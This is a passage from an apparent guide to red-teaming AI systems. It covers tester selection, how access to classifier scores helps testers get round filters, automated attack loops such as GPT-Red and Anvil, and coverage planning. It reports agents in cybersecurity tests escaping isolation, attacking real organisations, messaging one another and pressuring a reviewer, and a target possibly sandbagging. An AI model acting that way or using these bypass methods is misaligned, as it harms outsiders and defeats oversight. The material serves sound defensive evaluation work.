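Their training affected how they understood the task. Twenty treated it as a search through a huge number of possible prompts, and judged their work mainly by success rate, coverage and diversity. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as detecting a known kind of bad content. Nineteen concentrated on single messages, although several thought that conversations could reveal failures that single messages miss. The practitioners often had no particular user in mind, such as a teenager or an older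 person. A dataset built this way could easily miss the risk to the pensioner in the invented fraud example, who may believe a letter that a PhD student would dismiss.

Several interviews show how a tester's background can change a finding. One practitioner, who was building a dataset about stigmas, kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Another, working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. A third asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would affect their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on, so a tester who read only one of the languages would have reported only one of these problems.

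These are individual accounts, so we can't tell from them how often background changes a result. The sample is also clearly skewed, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people who had published datasets or papers and left out work on security exploits and code. Only three of the sixteen industry practitioners they invited took part. The interviews are therefore rather poor evidence about teams inside large companies, though they are good evidence about academic red-teaming.

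The practitioners also chose their human graders casually. Eight used people to check at least some results, and most of the eight reported no particular criteria for selecting them. One who had recruited graders through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, worried that anonymous workers might rush to earn credits. Another pointed out that only a professional can judge whether instructions for making a poison gas are accurate.

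*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts through which Microsoft aims to widen its pool of testers. The invented fraud company could do something similar on a small scale by pairing each security specialist with a fraud investigator. The specialist would try to get the assistant to write the letter, and the investigator would judge whether the letter could fool anyone. The company should also have at least one fluent speaker of every language in which it sells the assistant.

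### What deeper access gives testers

The attacker in the invented threat model has an ordinary account, so testers should use ordinary accounts when the company measures how often attacks succeed. Testers who are looking for weaknesses to fix can usually do better with more access.

Anthropic has described what it gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI. Both tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after the filters went into use.

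The testers had direct access to the classifiers' scores. An outside attacker learns little from a blocked message except that the filter blocked it. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and two versions of a message score 0.97 and 0.62. A tester who can see the scores knows that the second version is much closer to getting through and can continue from there. Over hundreds of attempts, this could save a lot of time.

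Documentation also saves time. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, weaknesses it already knew about, and detailed rules on which requests were forbidden and how to evaluate the answers. The testers could then go straight to the parts most likely to fail. They also had early prototypes, which let them find weaknesses before the filters protected any real users.

Unprotected versions help testers work out why an attack fails, because on the complete system it may be unclear whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could first make an attack work without defences and then adapt it as the defences became stronger. Some were "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safety training. Graders can also compare a jailbroken answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question.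 If the jailbroken answer is much vaguer, the jailbreak has obtained less than it seems to.

With this access, the government teams found that certain false annotations in a text could make it bypass an early filter. They also found several ways to disguise harmful requests and built software that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually. For one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards because a patch for that attack would not have stopped similar ones. Such a restructuring is probably the best result a discovery exercise can have, since it changes how the system handles attacks nobody has tried yet.

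Anthropic credits much of this success to the access and to long cooperation, with daily contact at critical times. This explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is Anthropic's own description of a partnership it values. Anthropic does not report the hours spent, the success rates, the number of weaknesses found, or measurements of the filters before and after the changes. No other team attempted the same task without the access.

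Access also affects what a result means. An outsider may be unable to find a jailbreak that testers found with the help of filter scores. But if skilled testers fail even when they can see the scores, that is stronger evidence of safety than if they fail without them. The company should report tests with and without access to the scores separately.

Some outside testers struggle to keep even ordinary access. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned their lab from its API after flagging the lab's red-teaming as a violation of its terms. Testers should therefore have written permission that names their accounts and covers any other company's models they use, including any used as a judge.

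### Testers' exposure to disturbing material

Testers who succeed have to read the harmful text they elicit. In the invented fraud exercise, this means scam letters, which few people would find upsetting. The text from an exercise on suicide, torture or child abuse can be much more distressing. Graders may be more affected than testers, because they read the harmful text elicited by the whole team.

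Content moderators do comparable work, and many of the precautions used to protect them should also help red-teamers. The company can describe the material before anyone agrees to take part, let people decline a topic or stop without losing pay, limit the hours they spend on the worst categories, and pay for counselling. It can also automate replay tests so that nobody has to reread old material after every fix. It is uncertain how much each precaution helps red-teamers, so the company should ask its testers what is helping, both during the exercise and at the end.

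Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people preparing red-team prompts had to make difficult judgements without clear guidance or support. A named person who answers questions about borderline cases would help them and make the grading more consistent.

Testers' right to decline a topic can skew the results. If most testers avoid a category and nobody records it, the report will show few failures there and the system will look safe. The company should count the attempts in each category and find willing specialists for those that others avoid.

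### Vetting people who work without filters

Unfiltered models give answers that filters would block, which makes them useful to testers but dangerous if misused. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

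Outside vendors had vetted these contractors. Anthropic found that many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models because a setting intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic was never reviewed.

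Anthropic later ran one of its models over everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

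This is only partly reassuring, because the conclusion depends on the model having flagged the dangerous conversations, and The Next Web doesn't mention any human check of a sample the model had passed as safe. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it hasn't found.

In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

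A company that relies on contractors should therefore keep its own list of everyone who can access an unfiltered model, and grant that access only for tasks that need it. It should set the screening standard itself and check that vendors meet it. Logging should always continue when a filter is turned off, and the company can check this by sending a harmless marked message and looking for it in the log. Most testers in the invented fraud exercise need no unfiltered access, because the threat model specifies the assistant with its filters on.

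### Containing agents under test

Testing AI agents, which can run programs and use other tools, creates a further danger because an agent can affect outsiders during the test. Evaluators often switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most extensive case. Agents in internal evaluations bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also found a way to leave messages for one another.

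Many agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the improvised message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. A team should therefore confirm that each task is solvable and give agents an acceptable way to stop.

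In late May, one OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, 22 days later. Staff under pressure often find an innocent explanation for an alert, so the team should decide beforehand which alerts end a run and who may restart it.

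Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a misconfiguration at its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open, although the prompts told the model that it had none. Anthropic's agents could therefore reach the internet without bypassing any barrier. A review of 141,006 runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into an organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total.

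In four of those runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The incidents began in April, and nobody noticed any of them until the review in July. Two simple checks before each run would have helped: trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and making sure that no fictional target has a real namesake.

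Anthropic (2026) later corrected parts of this account. Its first search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that everything was simulated. It now considers that explanation too generous, because the explanation relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

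To test the explanation, researchers restarted one model, Mythos 5, from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Software that looked for reckless behaviour in the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably in its tests. Monitors should therefore check actions and network traffic as well as the model's explanations.

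AISI had deliberately left internet access open to match what a capable human attacker could use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it.

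Some of AISI's prompts had wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. This fits OpenAI's experience with unsolved tasks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped everything within an hour. A monitor designed for the evaluation might have caught the actions three days earlier. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is building finer controls on what agents can reach.

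Anthropic has turned much of this into rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks these organisations to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that tasks are solvable, and run a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of scope. Before the evaluation, the model itself should try to escape the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

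Under the rules, evaluators should also write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the first sentence still applies, but the second becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction does not replace a barrier, and Anthropic has not yet published evidence of how much the new rules reduce such incidents.

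A chat assistant that only writes text needs much less containment. But if the invented fraud company later lets its assistant send email, a successful attack during testing could deliver a scam letter to a real pensioner. The company would then have to connect the test version to dummy mailboxes, block every other address, and try sending a harmless message to an outside address before each session to confirm that it doesn't arrive.

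## Automating the search for failures

The invented fraud exercise allows ten attempts at each of 300 goals, so testers may have to hold 3,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, and the company has to repeat much of it after every fix. Software can hold the same conversations overnight, but it makes some mistakes that human testers rarely make, and a few of these produce very high but misleading success rates.

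### The loop

Most automated methods repeat the same few steps. An attacker, usually another language model, receives a goal and writes an attempt. The target responds, and a judge checks whether the response meets the success criterion. If the attempt failed, a critic works out why, and the attacker uses the criticism to write the next attempt. The loop stops when an attempt succeeds or the attack budget runs out.

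Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, write this down formally. For a task *q*, let *x*ₖ be attack number *k*. Running the attack produces a record τₖ of what the target wrote and did, and the judge *J* turns the record into a verdict *y*ₖ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

τₖ = Exec(*q*, *x*ₖ),  *y*ₖ = *J*(*q*, τₖ).

After a failure, the critic *C* writes a criticism *c*ₖ and the proposer *P* writes the next attack:

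*c*ₖ = *C*(τₖ),  *x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ, *c*ₖ).

One model may do several of these jobs. Many systems replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, so the attacker can tell a near miss from a flat refusal. In the invented fraud exercise, the attacker might first ask outright for a parcel-scam text message and score 1 out of 10. The critic notes that the assistant objected to the stated purpose. The attacker changes the purpose and gets a list of warning signs, which scores 3. The attacker continues until the assistant writes a message that a scammer could send unchanged, or until its ten attempts run out.

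In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker model succeeded more often when it could see how the target had responded to earlier drafts than when its attempts were independent. Its tasks were to make an OpenAI model break its developer's instructions. More attempts helped in both conditions, but the advantage of seeing the responses was especially clear with large budgets. A description of an attack budget is therefore incomplete unless it includes both the number of attempts and whether each attempt could build on the last.

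### Prompted attackers, trained attackers and agents

The simplest attacker is an ordinary language model with written instructions to attack. It needs no retraining, so a team can set one up in an afternoon and replace the model when a better one appears. What it can reuse for a new goal depends on what the surrounding software stores. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts automated methods into those that keep prompts or trained attackers, those that keep an archive of varied attacks, and those that keep strategies and tools. A strategy is more likely to work for the next goal than a stored prompt, which may be useless for it.

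Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model by rewarding attempts that succeed, which makes similar attempts more likely. Perez and colleagues trained their red model this way in 2022. Wallace and colleagues describe a far larger version, OpenAI's GPT-Red, whose training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's biggest reinforcement-learning runs.

GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in text that an AI system reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In each round of training, software picks a task for a defending model and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as a single search result. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. Software checks that the attack obeys the rules and inserts it, and the defender continues its task. GPT-Red receives a reward if the defender takes the forbidden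 action. The defender receives a reward for resisting and for finishing its original task, because otherwise it could resist every attack by doing no work. Training then updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent.

An autonomous agent has tools and plans its own search. It might run many variations of a message, return to an earlier point in a conversation, or abandon an approach after several failures. The categories overlap. GPT-Red is a trained attacker, but it is also an agent because it has a terminal in which it can write programs that assemble attacks.

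GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. The scenarios came from a public contest in late 2025 and differed from those OpenAI had used in training, which makes the result more convincing. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that the target was GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-5.5, a general model, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote one attack per scenario, and did better when it could try drafts on the target first. Some of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from trying drafts on the target rather than from its training.

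### How automated attackers fail

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to find a second approach once one works. The most aggressive attacker in the study by Perez and colleagues had this problem. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers either repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work.

Developers have tried several remedies. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), OpenAI had a model generate many different attack goals and then trained the attacker on all of them. A prompt injection can aim at almost any unwanted behaviour, and no single grader covers them all, so the method also generates the rewards automatically. Wallace and colleagues train GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders, so that it can't rely on one model's quirks. In *AgenticRed* (2026), software evolves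 whole red-teaming systems and gives extra credit for successful attacks that differ in meaning from earlier ones.

A search that finds more types of attack can find fewer attacks in total. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) adapted a search method called Go-Explore to attack an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. One improved attacker found five attacks, all of the same type, while a group of several attackers found only two, each of a different type. These results illustrate the trade-off, but the numbers are too small to show how large it usually is.

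A more serious failure occurs when the judge counts harmless responses as successful attacks. The attacker optimises for the judge's verdict, so a long search will probably find the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. If 100 attempts at one goal all produce harmless responses, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A trained attacker can produce false successes much more often, because it learns to elicit responses that the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

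*Large Empirical Case Study* tried to make its findings more reliable by adding a bonus to the search's score for signs that the attacker's input had caused the target's behaviour. With the bonus alone, the search reported 18 findings, none of which was a real attack.

AgenticRed checked for the same problem by having five people review 200 random pairs of requests and responses. The automatic judge had a precision of 0.91, meaning that people agreed with about nine in ten of the successes it reported. This rules out the possibility that the search succeeded mostly by fooling the judge, but the judge would still be too imprecise for a release decision that depends on a few percentage points.

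Attackers can also earn rewards by breaking the rules of the exercise. Wallace and colleagues found many ways for an attacker to do this by editing parts of the defender's work that a real attacker couldn't reach. They use ordinary code and language-model checks to reject such attacks, and give them a reward of zero.

Finally, the attacker may be too weak. *Large Empirical Case Study* reports only two to six real attacks per method and attributes the low count to GPT-4o-mini's safety training. That model is old and small by current standards, so a more capable attacker might well have found many more. A weak attacker is hard to detect from the results because it produces the same low success rate as a strong safeguard.

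### Anvil against the bug bounties

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined abilities of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. The method had to work on the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet the January 2027 deadline. It declared on 6 October that it had met the goal.

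Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a comparison between an automated system and human bounty submissions on eight questions, each paired with three generations of classifier. The questions came from bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. The automated system found a more serious failure than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

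Anthropic published more detail in November and named the system Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's technical post, describes how it works. Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions, which attack the target in parallel and adjust their requests after each response. Staff can supply starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages, and Claude plans the rest of the search. In the cyber tests, most sessions included long runs of small changes to one request to find a version that the classifier would let through.

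The result is impressive, but the comparison favours Anvil in several ways. In one of the bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. If they found nothing for the other four, Anvil needed only a modest success to beat them on those questions. The 24 pairs are also less independent than they look, since an approach that gets past one generation of classifier may get past the next.

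The participants also had a different task. Anthropic asks bounty hunters for universal jailbreaks, so a sensible participant would look for one approach that works on every question and might neglect a better answer to a single one. Anthropic partly addressed this by comparing the two best universal jailbreak candidates from the latest bounty with three from Anvil. Anvil's were more harmful both on average and in the worst case, which agrees with the earlier result, though five candidates are a small sample.

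Differences in access are harder to rule out as an explanation for Anvil's advantage. Anvil has a tool for probing the classifier's scores, and the government testers could also see those scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that participants in an earlier round of human testing had API access to the defended model, so they could send it requests from their own programs. If the 2026 participants could not see the scores, part of Anvil's advantage came from information that any skilled person could have used.

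These objections matter much less to a developer deciding when to release a model than to the general claim that software is better than people at finding jailbreaks. The developer has hours or days to test before release, while attackers have weeks or months afterwards. It wants to know about the worst failures in time to fix them, and Anvil found worse failures sooner.

### The cyber tests and the disputed successes

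Anvil also attacked cybersecurity safeguards. An attempt succeeds only if the target carries out an attack in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers; a harmful answer alone is not enough. In one set of 41 tasks, the target had to exploit old vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

Anthropic ran Anvil with the target's safeguards on and off. According to 智东西, most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. Anvil still got Opus 5 to complete the great majority of tasks with the safeguards on, though they might stop a less capable attacker. Measuring only the success rate would have missed most of the safeguards' benefit, which was to make attacks take many more messages.

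Anthropic then compared Anvil with outside experts on 24 combinations of six tasks and four versions of its models. The experts tried 22 and reported success in 11 (50%). Anthropic inspected the records and found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. Anthropic counts an attack as successful only if the protected model carries out every step itself, which reduced the experts' successes to two of 22 (9%). Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

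Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the strict rule. If an unprotected model wrote the exploit, the attacker might not have needed the protected model, so the attack may reveal little about the protected model's safeguards. But a real attacker would readily combine models. Someone who gets the hardest step from a strong protected model and the easy steps from a weaker one has obtained the help that the safeguards should deny.

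It would be fairer to test the second model alone on the same tasks. Any task it can't complete should count as at least a partial success for the experts, but a task it completes without help is not evidence against the protected model. The team should tell testers about such a rule before they start. The strict rule changes the experts' success rate by a factor of more than five, but it doesn't change the ranking, because Anvil beat even the experts' own count.

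Anvil's third set of tests concerned classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. That ratio is a rather misleading measure of effort. The experts sent their requests in a little over 27 hours, about one per second, so they were clearly using scripts of their own, and each of Anvil's requests probably involved much more computation. The ratio also depends on only one discovery by each side, and the timing of a first discovery is largely luck. A better comparison is how much Anvil had achieved after the same number of requests. After about 102,200, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks. The worst leaks on each side were about equally serious.

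### How far the results depend on the attacker

Anthropic built Anvil, chose the tests, defined success and tested its own safeguards. It has little obvious reason to exaggerate how easily its classifiers fail, but it has a reason to present its red-teaming as the best, and it has publicly set itself the goal of making it so. An outside team with the same access could check the results fairly easily by rerunning Anvil alongside paid experts and giving both the same information and time.

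The results also depend heavily on the attacker. Anthropic compared Anvil with its best earlier system on 124 cybersecurity tasks, using a similar attack budget. The earlier system could rewind a conversation but had no tools for probing classifier scores or exploring complex strategies. It completed 75 tasks (60%), and Anvil completed 118 (95%). A company that had tested with only the earlier system would have concluded that the same product was much safer.

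Stronger versions of Claude also made Anvil more successful. OpenAI expects the attacker it trained against its Atlas browser agent to improve as the underlying models do. A success rate from an automated exercise therefore goes out of date even if the target never changes, because future attackers will have better models. A team has to keep the attacker fixed when comparing two versions of a safeguard, as Anthropic also does with Anvil, but should use the best attacker it can get when testing whether the current version is safe enough.

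Independent testers may be unable to use the best model for generating attacks. When Anthropic left the normal safeguards on the model that Anvil uses to attack, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of sessions, 85% of those at the first request. A real attacker who tried to copy Anvil with a public Claude model would presumably be blocked too, but could use a different model. Unless the developer grants an exemption, independent testers also have to use another model, which may be weaker. They may then report that the target is robust when the attacking model hardly managed to attack.

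### When a target attacks itself

A team without a good separate attacker could use the target to attack itself. Kang and colleagues, whose loop separates criticism from proposal, tested this approach on AI agents in simulated workplaces covering telecoms, office workflows, customer records and code. Some attacks gave the agent a malicious instruction directly, and others hid it in material the agent read. A judge then inspected the state of the simulation, so an attack counted only if the agent had done the harmful thing.

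Within each comparison, the same underlying model played every role. Only the session changed, meaning the continuous conversation in which the model worked.

| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A separate session | A separate session | 57.3% |
| The target's own session | A separate session | 63.2% |
| The target's own session | The target's own session | 46.2% |

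The target explained its own resistance well because its session still contained its inputs, actions and reasoning. An outside critic has to reconstruct these from a transcript, and a refusal, a tool error and a missing file can all lead to the same harmless result. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the target's session, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for Opus 4.7 under direct attack, from 42% to 25%.

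The target wrote poor attacks even when it had a good explanation to work from. Refusals account for much of this, but not all. They rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8% when the target's session also had to write the next attack. But GPT-5.1, running in OpenAI's own software for agents, refused only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate under direct attack still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues think this is consistent with sandbagging, or performing below one's ability, but they make no claim about motive. Another possible explanation is that the separate attacker kept a history of earlier attempts, which could have helped it write better ones.

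A smaller test with GPT-5.5 supports only part of this. Combining the target's explanation with a separate attacker again worked best in all four settings, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the ordering carried over. But in three of the four settings, letting the target both explain and write the attacks beat using separate sessions for both jobs, reversing the original order. The penalty for letting the target write the attacks was also smaller, between 2.4 and 10.6 points, compared with 17 overall in the original test. The paper's appendix lists the attack budget, exact task counts and number of runs among the details still to be specified, and it prints identical figures for direct attacks in telecoms and workflows, presumably by mistake. The finding about explanations seems fairly solid, but how badly targets write attacks probably varies a great deal by model.

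A developer can ask the target why an attack failed and pass the answer to a separate attacker. An outside attacker can often ask the same question, but the answer is likely to be less useful without the target's hidden reasoning. This is one more reason for developers to protect that reasoning. A test in which the critic sees the reasoning therefore assumes a better-informed attacker than most companies face.

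### Dividing the work between people and software

These results support giving software most of the search. It can work through a fixed list in hours and repeat the work after every fix, and in Anthropic's tests it found more serious failures than people did. When the goal is narrow and well defined and the judge is reliable, a company probably has little reason to keep paying people to make thousands of attempts by hand.

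People should decide what counts as harm, because software will optimize for any criterion it is given, even a bad one. They should also read a sample of the verdicts. If the software reports success on 40 of the 300 goals in the invented fraud exercise, two fraud investigators could read all 40 in a day. If they reject six because no victim would believe the message, the count falls to 34. They should read some of the reported failures too, since the judge may have wrongly failed a letter that a pensioner would find convincing.

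The remaining human hours are best spent where the software did badly. Anthropic's bounty hunters used some kinds of attack that Anvil never tried, although those attacks were less effective on average. The government testers who worked closely with Anthropic found a weakness serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards. A person who finds a new approach can also give it to the software as a starting strategy to try on all 300 goals.

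The evidence for this division is indirect, because the comparisons of Anvil and GPT-Red compared software with people and didn't test a mixed team against either one alone. The invented company could test the division with a small experiment. It could run the software first, give the investigators 40 hours on the goals the software failed to reach, and record how many they reach. It should then give the software the same extra time on those goals, from the same starting point, to see whether the investigators reached any that a longer run would not have.

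## Covering the range of harms

All 300 goals in the invented exercise are about fraud. Even if it goes well, the company will learn nothing about whether the assistant would encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm, and probably little about whether it would write scam letters in Polish. Automated search can hide such gaps, because a thousand successful attacks look like thorough testing even if they all exploit one weakness.

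### Building a coverage grid

A coverage grid is a table of everything a team might test. The rows are categories of harm. The columns are conditions under which the harm could occur, such as the language, the length of the conversation, the type of user and the tools available to the assistant. In each cell, the team enters its successes and attempts so far. Part of the invented company's grid might look like this:

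| Harm | English, one message | English, long conversation | Polish, one message | Polish, long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages | 100 of 2,000 | 130 of 1,000 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fake investment offers | 90 of 2,000 | 15 of 150 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 200 | Not tested | Not tested |

The overall success rate is 338 out of 6,370, or 5.3%. That figure doesn't show that the company made only 20 attempts in Polish.

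A full grid can become too large to fill. With 14 categories of harm, eight languages, two conversation lengths, three types of user and two sets of tools, it has 1,344 cells. Software testers often handle this by choosing cells so that every pair of entries from different dimensions occurs together at least once, which here takes only 112 cells. This method can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as one that appears only in long Polish conversations with web search switched on.

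The best axes depend on the system. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses 8 sources of risk, 14 ways for an agent to fail and 10 kinds of real-world harm, for 1,120 combinations. *SalamahBench* (2026) evaluates Arabic models by dialect as well as by category of harm. A company that treated Arabic as a single category couldn't see whether its assistant was less safe in one dialect than another.

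*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives an example of how much a test result can depend on the number of examples in the prompt. It uses published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal an email address from earlier in its input. The model never did so when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, but it revealed the address 51% of the time with one example and 84% with three. Reporting only the average, 45%, would hide these differences.

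Eticas, a commercial auditor, therefore grades a risk by its worst result and notes how widespread the serious results were. This is sensible for safety, but testing more cells can worsen the grade and never improve it. A thorough audit could therefore make a system look less safe than a careless audit would, so readers also need to see the grid.

Eticas also separates each risk from the ways it can arise. A model may reveal personal data from the current conversation, from its training text or from another customer's session. Eticas has tests for the first two and lists the third as untested.

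### Dividing the effort

The expected monthly harm from a cell is roughly the severity of one success times the number of attempts times the success rate. Red-teaming provides information only about the success rate, so an extra hour of testing is most useful where a success would be severe, many people would try, and the success rate is still very uncertain.

For each cell, the invented company can multiply severity, tries and the width of the plausible range of success rates, then divide its hours among the cells in proportion to the results. The table shows this calculation for four cells and 215 hours, with severity measured relative to one successful phishing message. Each plausible range covers the success rates consistent with the results in the grid.

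| Cell | Severity | Tries per month | Plausible success rate | Hours by this method | Hours by ease of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, English, one message | 1 | 2,000 | 4–6% | 20 | 31 |
| Phishing, Polish, long conversation | 1 | 200 | 6–51% | 45 | 123 |
| Fake investments, English, long conversation | 10 | 200 | 6–16% | 100 | 61 |
| Self-harm, English, long conversation | 500 | 10 | 0–2% | 50 | 0 |

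Dividing the hours equally would give each cell about 54, including English phishing, where little remains to be learned after 2,000 attempts. The allocation would also depend on how the company drew the grid. If it split fraud into ten rows and left self-harm as one, fraud would get ten times as many hours, even though the split wouldn't change either risk.

The last column divides the hours in proportion to the success rate so far, roughly as an attacker rewarded only for successes would. More than half the time goes to Polish phishing and none to self-harm. But 200 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of 1%, which would be alarming for a harm this severe.

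The severity scores are value judgements, and it is uncomfortable to write down that encouraging self-harm is 500 times as bad as a phishing message. But any division of hours implies such a number, and writing it down lets people dispute it. The number of tries is often a guess, especially for rare catastrophic harms, so the company should reserve a minimum number of hours for the most severe categories and make a few attempts in every cell, whatever the formula gives. It should also recalculate after each round, because testing narrows the plausible ranges.

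### What published lists of harms leave out

A company can take its rows from a published list, but the lists differ a lot. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% included the welfare of AI systems. Two lists may also use the same word for different risks. "Privacy" may mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government uses AI for surveillance.

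A particularly serious gap is harm that a model causes without a malicious user. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, has 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation, elections and abuse of code-running tools, but none for a model that evades human oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap in Meta's framework for catastrophic risks, which covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks but omitted loss of control, nuclear risks, persuasion and AI research by AI. The European Union's code of practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out.

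*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 questions from public benchmarks and found none about evading oversight, self-replication or AI research. Evaluators have since begun to fill this gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes loss of control as one of its nine risk areas and tests for it by measuring how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating is only a small part of what people fear about loss of control, so having a test for this risk is weaker evidence of coverage than it looks.

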